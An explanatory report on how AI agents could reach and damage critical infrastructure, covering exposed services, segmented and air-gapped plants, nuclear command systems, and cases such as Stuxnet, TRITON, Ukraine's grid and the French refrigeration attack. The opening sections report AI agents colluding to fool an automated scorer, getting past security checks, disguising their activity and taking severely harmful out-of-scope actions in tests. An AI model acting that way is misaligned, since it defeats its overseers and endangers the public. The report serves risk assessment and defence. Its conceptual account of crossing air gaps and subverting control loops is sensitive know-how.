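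The Hugging Face agents helped each other, which is harder to explain as pursuit of an assigned task. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something useful for the others. Many already expected to fail, so they had less to lose, but one gave up a very large remaining budget after other agents urged it to. Nobody had told these agents to help a group cheat. Their cooperation may have been an unintended result of training them to cooperate rather than a hidden plan.

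Evidence of concealment is also mixed. Anthropic saw no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but Mythos 5 did try to disguise its activity in AISI's runs, which Anthropic had not yet assessed. The Hugging Face agents often discussed how to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. METR warns that its search could have missed stronger examples.

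Newer models may behave somewhat better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped if the targets had been real.

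## Which systems are hardest to reach, and what separates them from the internet?

In every attack described so far, the agent had a network path to its target, even when the people running the agent believed there was none. The systems that run power stations, military networks and nuclear forces are supposed to have no such path. Some don't, but many are connected because the business needs it or somebody forgot to remove the connection.

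### Three kinds of difficulty

A system may be hard to attack from a distance because nothing connects it to the outside, because its equipment is too old or unusual for most intruders to understand, or because people watch it closely. AI agents affect these three barriers very differently, though discussions of critical infrastructure often don't distinguish between them.

Suppose the regional water company's pump controllers have no cable or radio link to any other network. An agent in the billing system can't send them commands, however capable it is. Someone would first have to carry code to the controllers or connect them to a network. Code carried across the gap also can't communicate with the model outside. The models that took over Zero Energy run on servers with specialised chips, and the old computers in a pumping station couldn't run them. A program brought in on a USB drive would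 therefore have to work without the agent, unless the attacker included a much smaller and less capable model.

Unfamiliar equipment is a weaker obstacle. Attacking a 1990s controller that used a protocol few hackers had seen used to require a specialist or months of study. An agent can read the manual in minutes and start testing guesses. The Zero Energy models did original research without internet access, and Mythos Preview eventually finished AISI's simulated attack on industrial controls, so agents can probably learn many systems they haven't encountered before. Trial and error is riskier for an attacker in a real plant, where a wrong command may stop a pump and bring an engineer to investigate. Some of the wiring may also be documented only on paper in the site office. Still, the NCSC doesn't count on age as a defence. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised organisations to take offline any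 legacy systems they can't effectively scan, patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Old systems are often unconnected, and the missing connection protects them much more than their age does. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to its nuclear forces. A determined attacker could have learned how the disks worked, but the system had no internet address to attack. Giving such a machine a modern network connection would remove most of its protection, even if the rest of its technology remained unfamiliar.

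Close supervision is another protection, because a control-room operator who sees a tank filling too fast can shut a valve by hand without knowing how an intruder got in. But operators depend on their instruments, which an attacker can falsify. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, played back recorded readings from normal operation while it changed the centrifuges' speed. Many plants also have little ability to detect an intruder on the control network itself. The SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains security staff, surveys industrial operators every year. Its *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only 10% of respondents had full threat detection at the level of the plant where supervisory controls and operators' screens sit.

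AISI's ranges had no human defenders, so they can't show how well agents would cope with this kind of supervision.

### Exposed services, offices and clouds

The easiest systems to reach are those that anyone on the internet can contact. Their only barriers are a login page and the quality of the software behind it. These keep out an intruder who has no password and can't find a flaw, but they don't prevent him from trying. Attackers entered a South Korean bank through one such system, a loan brokers' service.

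Industrial equipment can also be exposed to the internet. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that was reachable from the internet. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. A pump controller with a public address is about as easy to reach as a website, so a machine's importance is a poor guide to how well it is separated from the internet.

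Office networks are one step further from the internet. Firewalls block most incoming traffic, staff have to prove who they are, and well-run companies divide their networks so that a clerk's account can reach only the systems a clerk needs. These measures stop many intruders who have found one weak machine. But email, web traffic, suppliers' connections and valid passwords pass between the office network and the internet every day, because the office couldn't function without them.

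Cloud services weaken the boundary between a company's systems and the internet. The company's files sit on another firm's computers, and anyone with the right credential can open them from anywhere. The theft of one ConnectWise credential put hundreds of organisations at risk without an intruder having to break into their on-site networks.

Some plants now depend on the cloud as well. *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024) gives the share of respondents using it for industrial applications as 26% in the summary and 39% in the main text, without explaining the difference. Most of the use was for monitoring, but nearly a third of cloud users had operator control functions there, up from 22% a year earlier. Only 18% of energy companies used the cloud at all, probably because US grid rules make it difficult.

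### Plants behind segmented networks

Most plants that keep their controls off the internet still exchange data with an office. A water company, for example, needs to know how much water it has pumped to send bills. Segmentation means dividing the networks and allowing only certain traffic between them. A typical design has a buffer zone with a firewall on each side. The plant puts its readings in the buffer zone and the office collects them there, so no office computer connects directly to a controller. Engineers who work from home connect to a single, closely guarded computer and reach the plant's network through it.

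An intruder with a clerk's account has to find a route from the office network to the plant that the firewalls permit. The usual routes are the engineers' remote access, the server that distributes software updates, and the laptop that a maintenance contractor connects to the office network and later to the plant's. The company can't close them all because each serves a legitimate purpose.

In the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers tricked office staff at three regional electricity distributors into opening infected documents, spent months collecting credentials, and then used the companies' own remote access to reach the controls. The stolen credentials let them pass through the firewalls between office and plant as authorised users. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.

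In nearly 46% of the non-ransomware industrial incidents that survey respondents described in 2024, the attacker came in through a compromised IT system, SecurityWeek reports. Infected USB drives, suppliers, external remote services and internet-exposed devices each featured in roughly 20%. Respondents could choose more than one answer. These percentages are shaky because the sample seems to have been small. They all fit a total of 59 answers, so 46% would be 27 incidents.

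In the 2025 survey, half of all reported incidents involved unauthorised external access. Christopher also found that 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of the ways into their plant networks, or no inventory at all. Many remote connections date from 2020, when plants hurriedly added remote access to keep working through the pandemic. According to the SANS Institute, many never returned to proper controls.

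Segmentation is useful even when it fails to keep an intruder out. The SANS Institute, discussing 2026 threat data, says the same kinds of intrusion were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in plants with well-designed networks. This matters against agents, which can search persistently for the one permitted route but tend to generate a lot of detectable activity. The Astra models got past the internal divisions in Zero Energy, but every part of it was an office-type network full of familiar Windows software, and nobody was monitoring for that activity.

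### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway physically prevents data from entering the plant, whereas a firewall relies on software rules that somebody can get wrong. In the common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to a light sensor on the office side. The plant can send out pump readings all day, but even an attacker with a stolen password or a software flaw can't send anything back, because the office side has no light source and the plant side has no sensor.

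The US nuclear regulator's guidance calls for data to flow only outward from the most critical networks in a nuclear power station. Other operators use one-way gateways to monitor a process from head office when they don't need to control it from there.

A gateway lets an agent in the office network read data from the plant but not act on it. The agent may learn a good deal from the readings about how the plant runs, but it can't run tests to see how the plant responds. It could falsify the office's copy of the readings to try to mislead someone in the control room into a bad decision, but the attack would then depend on that person, who also has the true readings on screen.

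The plant still needs software updates, changes to settings, and repaired parts that come back from the supplier with new code in them. None of this can pass through the gateway, so staff carry it in or temporarily connect a device. The gateway therefore moves the inbound risk to removable media, maintenance laptops and suppliers, where it is smaller and guards can inspect what arrives.

The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. Classified networks sometimes use the same hardware in reverse, so that reports can enter but secrets can't leave. A malicious file could still enter with the reports.

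There is no well-known case of a remote attacker sending commands backwards through a one-way gateway. The more realistic danger is a second connection that bypasses the gateway. In January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. The station's firewall would have blocked it, but Slammer came in through a contractor's link that bypassed the firewall. A one-way gateway in the same place would have been bypassed too. The infection knocked out a display of safety information for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down.

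### Air-gapped plants and classified networks

An air-gapped network can be large. The US military's network for secret information has hundreds of thousands of users around the world, and its encrypted traffic travels separately from the public internet. An intruder who gets into such a network may be able to move laterally to many other machines. In 2008, an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East introduced a program called Agent.btz to both classified and unclassified US networks. Removing it took about 14 months.

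The best public evidence on how attackers cross air gaps is a review by the security company ESET (2021) of all 17 publicly known sets of malware built for the purpose over 15 years. All of them used USB drives to carry data across. ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack using the other physical channels that researchers have shown can get data out of isolated computers. So in every known case, a person had to carry a drive between the two sides.

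That person didn't have to be an accomplice. Most of the 17 were what ESET calls connected frameworks, which the attacker ran entirely from a distance. They infected an internet-connected computer, waited for somebody to plug in a USB drive, and copied malicious code onto the drive. An employee then took it to the isolated network without knowing what was on it. The rarer offline frameworks used no internet-connected computer and seemed to involve an operator or collaborator on site.

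An AI agent can't carry a USB drive into a plant, but it can do the remote part of a connected attack. It could work out which contractors service the plant, break into their computers and put malicious code on the USB drives they use. Infecting more contractors' computers would raise the chance that one of them carries the code inside. The agent would still have to wait for someone to make the trip and couldn't speed it up.

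Once the code is inside, its link to the attacker is very slow. About half of the 17 sets could only send data out, so their makers could not send new orders. The others could receive commands from the drive, but most accepted only a few, such as copying certain files. If a technician brings a drive once a week and each visit allows one turn of the loop, an agent that needs 100 turns would take almost two years. An attacker could put many commands on one drive, but would have to choose them all before seeing the result of the first.

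All 17 were built for spying, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET attributes them all to advanced, persistent attackers of the kind states typically sponsor. Criminals had little reason to build such tools when connected companies were much easier to rob. Cheaper agents might make the remote half of the work more attractive to criminals, but a gang that wants money would probably still choose a connected company.

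A review of known attacks misses undiscovered ones, and there may be many. Isolated computers don't send data to security companies, and several of the 17 attacks had run for years before anyone exposed them. All 17 targeted Windows, so the review may also be missing attacks on other systems. But a later case fits the pattern. A group called GoldenJackal also used USB drives to steal data from air-gapped government systems, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

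The defences are mostly simple. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning every drive before it is plugged in, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. Disabling ports also helps against staff who deliberately carry secrets out, as Chelsea Manning did from US military networks in 2010. Whether an agent could persuade or pay somebody to carry a drive in is a separate question.

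### What it took to cross the gap at Natanz

Stuxnet is the most famous program to have crossed an air gap, and the public record of the resources and effort it required is unusually good. Journalists and security researchers have traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. It targeted Natanz, the Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. Work on it reportedly began around 2006, and researchers discovered it in 2010.

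Symantec, a security company that analyzed Stuxnet, estimated that building it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Stuxnet used four zero-days, when most attacks use none, and carried digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Its makers couldn't control it once it was inside the plant, so they had to build in everything it would need.

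The attackers therefore had to know the plant in great detail before they started. Stuxnet checked for a particular arrangement of controllers and motors before it did anything, and only somebody with inside information could have described that arrangement. In 2019, journalists reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who supplied information about Natanz and helped get an early version into the plant on a USB drive.

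The developers also needed somewhere to practise. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States built replicas of part of the plant, using centrifuges of the same basic design that Libya had given up in 2003. (Why sabotage needs such rehearsal is a matter of engineering rather than of access.)

Later versions of Stuxnet may not have needed an insider. Symantec traced the infections it could reconstruct to five organisations in Iran, some of which supplied industrial plants. Their staff probably carried the program into Natanz without knowing it. Stuxnet is therefore a precedent for using either a recruited helper or an unwitting one.

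Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, probably at least some of them because of Stuxnet, but the plant kept enriching uranium. Stuxnet also spread well beyond its target, to roughly 100,000 computers by September 2010, so code that crosses an air gap may not stay on the other side.

An AI agent could greatly reduce some of this effort. Models can now find zero-days and write complex software, so the programming might take weeks instead of months. They could probably also do much of the work of breaking into suppliers. But an agent couldn't obtain centrifuges or recruit an engineer in the same way, and it could find a sealed plant's layout online only if someone had put it there. Faster software development would therefore remove only part of the effort of attacking an air-gapped target, and perhaps the smaller part.

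### How many systems are really isolated?

In the 2024 SANS survey, about 16% of respondents chose "air gap or physically isolated" when asked how their plant's internal control network connects to its safety systems, the equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. Some writers have used this figure to claim that only 16% of organisations have air-gapped OT or safety systems, which is broader than what the question covered. A plant could isolate its safety systems from a control network that is joined to the office, or connect the two through a firewall and have no link to the outside world. The figure is useful for judging how easily an intruder who already controls a plant could reach the safety systems, but it doesn't show how many plants are cut off from the internet.

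In the same survey, 22% of respondents' organisations had at least one industrial system that was either on the office network or connected to both the office and industrial networks. Of that group, 34% also had their safety systems on the office network, which is about 7% of all respondents. In those plants, an intruder who got in through an infected email might reach the safety systems, the last line of defence, without crossing any serious barrier.

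The newer evidence doesn't give a better count. In the 2025 survey, 17% of respondents reported no cloud use in either OT or IT, but a company can use cloud email while its plant is disconnected, or avoid the cloud and still have a controller on the public internet. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) announced a November 2026 presentation of the next survey, which is due to cover gaps in OT security architecture, among other subjects.

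All these surveys rely on what people believe about their own networks, and those beliefs are often wrong. Only 74% of the 2024 respondents had documented the boundary between IT and OT. Even specialists misjudge their own networks, as Anthropic did with its open internet connection and AISI did with the Zero Energy router. A water company with two IT staff has probably missed more. So fewer plants are probably isolated than operators would say, though nobody knows how many fewer.

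An operator's mistaken belief that a system is isolated becomes more dangerous when AI agents can search for forgotten modems and contractors' links as easily as for neglected servers. But the operator can have an agent look for such links first, and has the advantage of being able to inspect the building in person.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is made up of many systems. In the United States, these include satellites and radars that detect missile launches, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, several kinds of radio and satellite link, and the equipment in missile launch centres, submarines and bombers. Different parts have different barriers, so whether NC3 is air-gapped depends on which part is meant.

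The parts closest to the weapons have all three kinds of protection. Much of the equipment is old and has few connections to anything else, which is largely why US Strategic Command's leadership has told senators that the cyber threat to the existing system is "fairly minimal". A launch order also needs valid codes, and crews have to check it and act together before a weapon can leave. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that states can put physical controls and human overrides on strategic weapons, and that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. Those statements concern the states' own use of AI and would not by themselves keep out an intruder's agent.

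Officials' confidence in this separation deserves some caution, because they have overestimated it before. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of nuclear policy, described a 1990s Pentagon review that found a weakness in the radio network for sending launch orders to submarines, which might have let outsiders insert a false order. The Navy had to create new procedures for crews to confirm that an order was real. Nobody is known to have used the weakness.

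In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. The cause was a badly fitted circuit card rather than an attack, but the investigations that followed found weaknesses that an attacker could have used to disable missiles. Three years later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that most US nuclear systems had not been assessed end to end against the most capable cyber attackers. Most of what the military has found and fixed since then is secret.

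NC3 is easier to reach where it shares equipment with conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. The US satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect ordinary missiles, and commanders credited them with warning troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile strike in January 2020. One family of US communications satellites carries both nuclear orders and battlefield messages, and several allies use it too. More users mean more ground stations, terminals and suppliers that an intruder could target.

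Access to a shared satellite doesn't give an intruder control of a missile. An intruder might block messages by attacking a shared ground station, without knowing any nuclear codes. Creating a false warning would be harder, because separate satellites and radars are supposed to confirm each other. Issuing a launch order would also require getting past the codes and the crews. Even the easier attacks could be very dangerous in a crisis, since a government that loses contact with its warning satellites may wonder whether a nuclear attack is beginning.

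Entanglement also means that an attacker could affect NC3 by mistake. An agent ordered to disrupt a conventional military network may be unable to tell that the network carries nuclear orders, because that is secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's accidental victims moved into whatever systems gave them useful access. A careful human operator who recognised a nuclear system might stop, but nobody has published a test of whether an agent would.

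Modernisation can make military systems easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. Commanders want faster links, combined sensor data and equipment that works together, all of which add software and connections to systems that have been protected by lacking them. But new equipment can also have proper encryption and monitoring, and the US Space Force plans to move nuclear and battlefield communications onto separate satellites. Public information isn't enough to tell which effect will be larger.

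Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states' systems. China and Russia publish little about how theirs connect, and outsiders cannot check the claims of states that say theirs are isolated. The US record is probably the best documented because the United States publishes more, so it isn't evidence that US systems are the weakest.

### The classes compared

The systems below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to reach. An individual system can differ greatly from this order, as the water controller in Pennsylvania did.

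| Class | What stands in the way | Known precedent | What an agent changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed services | A login and the quality of the software | South Korean bank portals, 2026; Pennsylvania water controller, 2023 | Makes it cheap to examine every neglected service |
| Office and cloud networks | Firewalls, identity checks, limits on each account | ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Speeds up lateral movement and lets one operator attack more organisations |
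| OT behind segmented networks | Firewalls, a buffer zone, controlled remote access | Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Searches patiently for a permitted route and learns unfamiliar equipment, but may be noticed |
| Networks behind one-way gateways | Hardware with no return path | No well-known case of remote commands crossing one; Davis-Besse, 2003, shows how a second link can bypass a barrier | Nothing at the gateway itself; helps to find other links and compromise suppliers |
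| Air-gapped plants and classified networks | No connection, so a person has to carry something in | Stuxnet; Agent.btz, 2008; GoldenJackal | Can infect more potential carriers, but loses close control once the code is inside |
| NC3 | A mixture of isolation, old equipment, codes and crews | Weaknesses found in the 1990s and after 2010; no public case of an outsider issuing a launch order | Little where there is no connection; more risk to shared satellites, ground stations and suppliers |

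## When does access to industrial controls become physical damage?

An intruder inside a plant's control network can send commands to pumps, valves and switches, but most of those commands do little harm because engineers design the equipment to start, stop and change speed every day. To break it, the intruder has to push the process past a physical limit and hold it there while operators, safety systems and mechanical devices work to bring it back.

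### The control loop

Most industrial equipment runs in a loop with three parts. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with the value operators have set. An actuator, such as a pump or a motorised valve, then carries out the controller's command. If a water company wants 4 metres of water in a tank and the sensor reads 3.5, the controller starts the pump and stops it when the reading reaches 4. The controller is usually a small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). It can run the loop without help while operators watch the readings on a screen.

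An intruder can interfere with any part of the loop. False readings can cause a working controller to issue the wrong commands, and altered settings can cause it to do so even when the readings are correct. The intruder may also be able to command the pump to run regardless of the level.

The water still takes time to move. If the tank has room for another 200 cubic metres and the pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, filling it takes two hours, no matter how fast an agent issues commands. Any surplus then leaves through an overflow pipe. Other processes are faster, and the pressure in a chemical reactor can become dangerous within minutes.

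### Blinding, stopping and destroying

The easiest thing for an intruder to do is stop operators from seeing the state of the process. An intruder can wipe or lock their computers without knowing what the plant makes, and at Davis-Besse a self-copying program disabled a safety display without anyone directing it. The controllers usually keep working, and staff can walk round and read the gauges. Showing operators a convincing false picture, as Stuxnet did, takes far more knowledge than blanking their screens.

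An attacker usually needs a working command to stop the process, but sometimes the owner stops it instead. In May 2021, criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and the company shut its fuel pipeline for five days as a precaution. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. A shutdown like this can be very expensive, but the equipment is undamaged and staff can restart it.

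Destroying equipment is much harder, and there are few known cases besides Stuxnet. In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported that intruders had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where a blast furnace could not be shut down properly, but the office never named the plant. Only a small number of malware attacks on physical infrastructure of any kind are known, according to UC Santa Cruz's account of its researchers' work on attacks against Ukraine's grid. In a 2007 test, engineers at a US government laboratory destroyed a diesel generator using only commands, but they had chosen the generator and could study it beforehand.

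### Knowledge, tailoring and testing

An intruder who wants to destroy something first has to work out what the controls do. A controller may identify an output only by a number, without indicating whether it runs a chlorine pump or the car park lights. The intruder then has to learn which limit matters, how close the process normally runs to it, and what will happen as the process approaches it.

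Some people already know how to turn access to industrial controls into physical damage. In 2000, a man who had worked for the firm that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop and radio equipment in his car to release untreated sewage into parks and waterways there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Thwarting Insider Threats, Ransomware and Protecting Water and Wastewater Facilities* gives the volume as millions of gallons, but the usual figure is about 800,000 litres, or a little over 200,000 US gallons.

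An attack that works at one plant may do nothing at another with the same controllers, because the pipes, motors and limits differ. Lee and Conway argue in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that such differences made infrastructure defensible for decades, but think this protection is weakening as plants adopt the same equipment and software. Their main example is PIPEDREAM, a set of attack tools that can work in almost any industrial environment, which US agencies and private companies found before anyone had used it. Lee has a commercial interest in the warning because he runs Dragos, a company that sells industrial security. Reusable tools also make it easier only to send commands to controllers, and an attacker still has to work out which commands would wreck a particular plant.

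AI agents probably help least with testing an attack, because trial and error on live equipment can reveal the intruder. An agent could practise on a simulation instead, but one that leaves out a worn bearing or an undocumented valve can give misleading results. Stuxnet's makers reportedly built replicas with real centrifuges for this reason.

### Springs, fuses and other passive devices

Many plants have electronic safety systems, so an intruder who reaches one may be able to reprogram it. Engineers therefore also install passive devices, which work by physical force alone and have no software to attack.

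A pressure-relief valve is a common example. A spring presses a disc over an opening in a tank, and the gas inside pushes back with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the disc:

F = P × A

If a relief valve's disc has an area of 10 square centimetres (0.001 square metres) and its spring presses with 1,000 newtons, the valve begins to open when the gas is 1,000,000 pascals, or about ten atmospheres, above the outside pressure. The valve will still open at that pressure even if an intruder falsifies every reading in the control room. To change the opening pressure, someone has to go to the valve and adjust it with a tool.

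Fuses that melt when the current is too high work on the same principle. So does a chemical pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, even at full speed.

But each passive device protects against only one danger. Although software can't override the spring in a relief valve, the valve won't stop a motor from shaking itself apart. It can also release gas only as fast as its size allows. It may have rusted shut, or the gas it releases may be poisonous.

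### TRITON

In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware called TRITON, or TRISIS, on the safety controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. US prosecutors, who charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute in 2022, allege that the malware's makers designed it to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down.

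The plant shut down twice. After the first shutdown, in June, staff looked for an equipment failure and restarted the plant. Investigators found the malware only after the second, in August.

The intruders got further into a plant's defences than almost anyone before them, but the only known physical effect was two shutdowns. Even if TRITON had worked perfectly, it would not have caused an accident by itself, because a plant with a disabled safety system keeps running normally until something else goes wrong. The intruders would also have had to upset the process, and any relief valves would still have opened. Lee and Conway attribute "lethal intent" to the malware's makers. The choice of target supports that reading, but nobody has published a plan for the accident they may have intended.

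The case is only partly reassuring, because a mistake in the malware exposed the intruders. Without that mistake, they might have stayed in the safety system much longer and had time to prepare the rest of the attack.

### Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

Once the December 2015 attackers had reached the electricity distributors' controls, they cut the power by opening circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). This required no special technique because, as Lee and Conway point out, such controls are meant to open breakers. The attackers also disrupted telephones and wiped computers to slow the response.

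The attackers prepared for far longer than the blackout lasted. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* dates the start of their reconnaissance to about six months before the attack, while Idaho National Laboratory thinks they may have first gained access 19 months before. The utilities restored power within six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), teaching material from a Munich university, gives a range of one to six hours, so many customers probably waited less than six.

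The attackers destroyed some equipment, mostly hard drives and the small converters that carried commands to the breakers. The wires and transformers remained intact, but the utilities could no longer control the breakers remotely. More than two months later, staff were still operating substations by hand, and Lee and Conway report that the utilities lacked automation for almost a year.

Lee and Conway warn against treating the six-hour recovery as a success for cyber defence, because it depended on operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. A more automated utility with fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the physical effect. Replacing them with AI systems could remove that barrier and make recovery harder.

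In December 2016, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware called CRASHOVERRIDE, or Industroyer, which issued the switching commands itself.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Three regional distributors | One transmission substation |
| Customers affected | About 225,000 | No reliable count; about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use |
| Time to carry out the switching | 45 minutes, with about 20 people | 45 seconds |
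| Time to restore power | Up to six hours | About one hour |
| Known damage | Hard drives and communications converters | None to grid equipment |

The switching times come from Lee and Conway. BlastWave, a security vendor, gives the one-hour outage in its summary, *Ukrenergo Kyiv Power Outage (2016)*, but UC Santa Cruz says the blackouts caused by Industroyer lasted hours.

The 2016 attack was 60 times as fast, but the blackout was probably shorter. How long people go without power depends mostly on what is broken and how quickly staff can restore power, and faster switching changes neither. The attackers may have hoped to do much more damage. Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable relays that protect grid equipment, so that restoring the power might damage the equipment, but this attempt failed.

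Automation could still help an attacker hit many substations at once. Lee and Conway say the CRASHOVERRIDE malware could scale to every transmission substation in the world that has the right equipment, but an attacker would first have to get into each one and configure the malware for it.

### The French refrigeration attack

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers made refrigerators and freezers heat up in hundreds of French supermarkets. They reached central refrigeration controllers that were on the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely, and started prolonged defrost cycles, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Defrosting is a normal function that uses heat to remove ice.

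*Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses* (2026) reported that fridges at Intermarché stores had stayed at 50°C for six hours. It and other early reports put the number of Intermarché stores affected at about 150, but the chain's owner later gave a figure of 300. France's economy minister put the total across all chains at about 700 sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The attack also affected the country's public blood bank.

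The main loss was food. One store manager in Normandy threw out €3,000 of products but had his equipment running again the same day. If every site had lost that much, the total would be about €2 million, though some stores probably lost far more. There were also reports of fires, and prosecutors are investigating their connection with the attack, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

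The Paris prosecutor said the attackers turned off the high-temperature alarms at the same time, according to World Journal's Chinese-language article *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. At a store near Bordeaux, the heat set off an automatic sprinkler. Most sprinklers respond directly to heat, so turning off an electronic alarm doesn't disable them. The owner told *Le Monde* that a delivery driver noticed the flooding at about 4 a.m., roughly five hours after the attack probably began. Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* repeats this account in Romanian.

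This attack needed very little of the preparation that usually makes physical damage difficult. Many stores used similar controllers, a built-in function could ruin the goods, and few people were around at night. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said a 15-year-old could have done it. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, said most of the affected units were old models that no longer received updates.

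France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and prosecutors are investigating the head of one of their cyber units and two deputies. Báo Mới's Vietnamese-language article *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* reports that Iran's foreign ministry rejects the accusation. It also describes similar attacks on supermarkets in at least nine other European countries in early November, with no established link to the French one.

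On 12 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He did not name the model or give any evidence. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* criticises him for this. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the dispute, but it is right about the lack of public evidence. The attackers could have used an AI model, but the attack was simple and doesn't suggest they needed one.

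### Where AI has touched industrial systems

The evidence of AI use is much stronger for an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos studied about 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attackers used Claude to plan and carry out the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT models mainly to analyse the data they collected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

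In the utility's office network, Claude found a system connected to the industrial side and identified it as a valuable target without being told to look for one. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and helped the attackers try to log in, but the attempt failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques and no evidence that the attackers had compromised any operational systems.

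Dragos believes the attackers had no earlier interest in industrial systems. Before AI agents, intruders like these might have taken the customer records and left without recognising the link to the pumps. AI agents may therefore increase the number of attackers who try to reach industrial controls, even if most do not know how to damage a plant.

On 19 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used line of Siemens controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet and disguising their scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies thought the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's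 *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*.

Minnesota reported at least 30 incidents at water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. Security specialists suspect Iran, but US agencies had not formally blamed it by the time of the August warning. Public accounts don't establish that the AI-generated scripts caused the pressure changes.

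Axios also relays a report by *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the wider electricity supply. Neither the type of plant nor the equipment the hackers reached is public, so it is unclear whether the hackers shut it down or its operators did as a precaution.

Researchers have also tested AI directly on industrial equipment. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. These tests concern taking over a controller, which is only part of damaging the machinery it runs.

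### From a simulated plant to a real one

Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence that an AI agent can sometimes get from an office network to simulated industrial controls and achieve a set goal there without human help. An agent with that ability could probably stop some poorly protected processes.

AISI's results on the range are much weaker evidence about destroying equipment. AISI says they don't show how such abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems. The range's designers also had to choose a goal that an agent could reach and that they could score. In a real plant, an attacker's goal may not be reachable, and a command that should wreck a pump may only trip a switch.

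AISI could also restart the simulation after each of the seven failed attempts, which an attacker can't do with a real plant. A more informative test would use real machinery with working safety systems and passive devices, and measure how often an agent damages something before the process shuts down.

### A blackout for 100 million people

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report by Van der Merwe, considers an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that the attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

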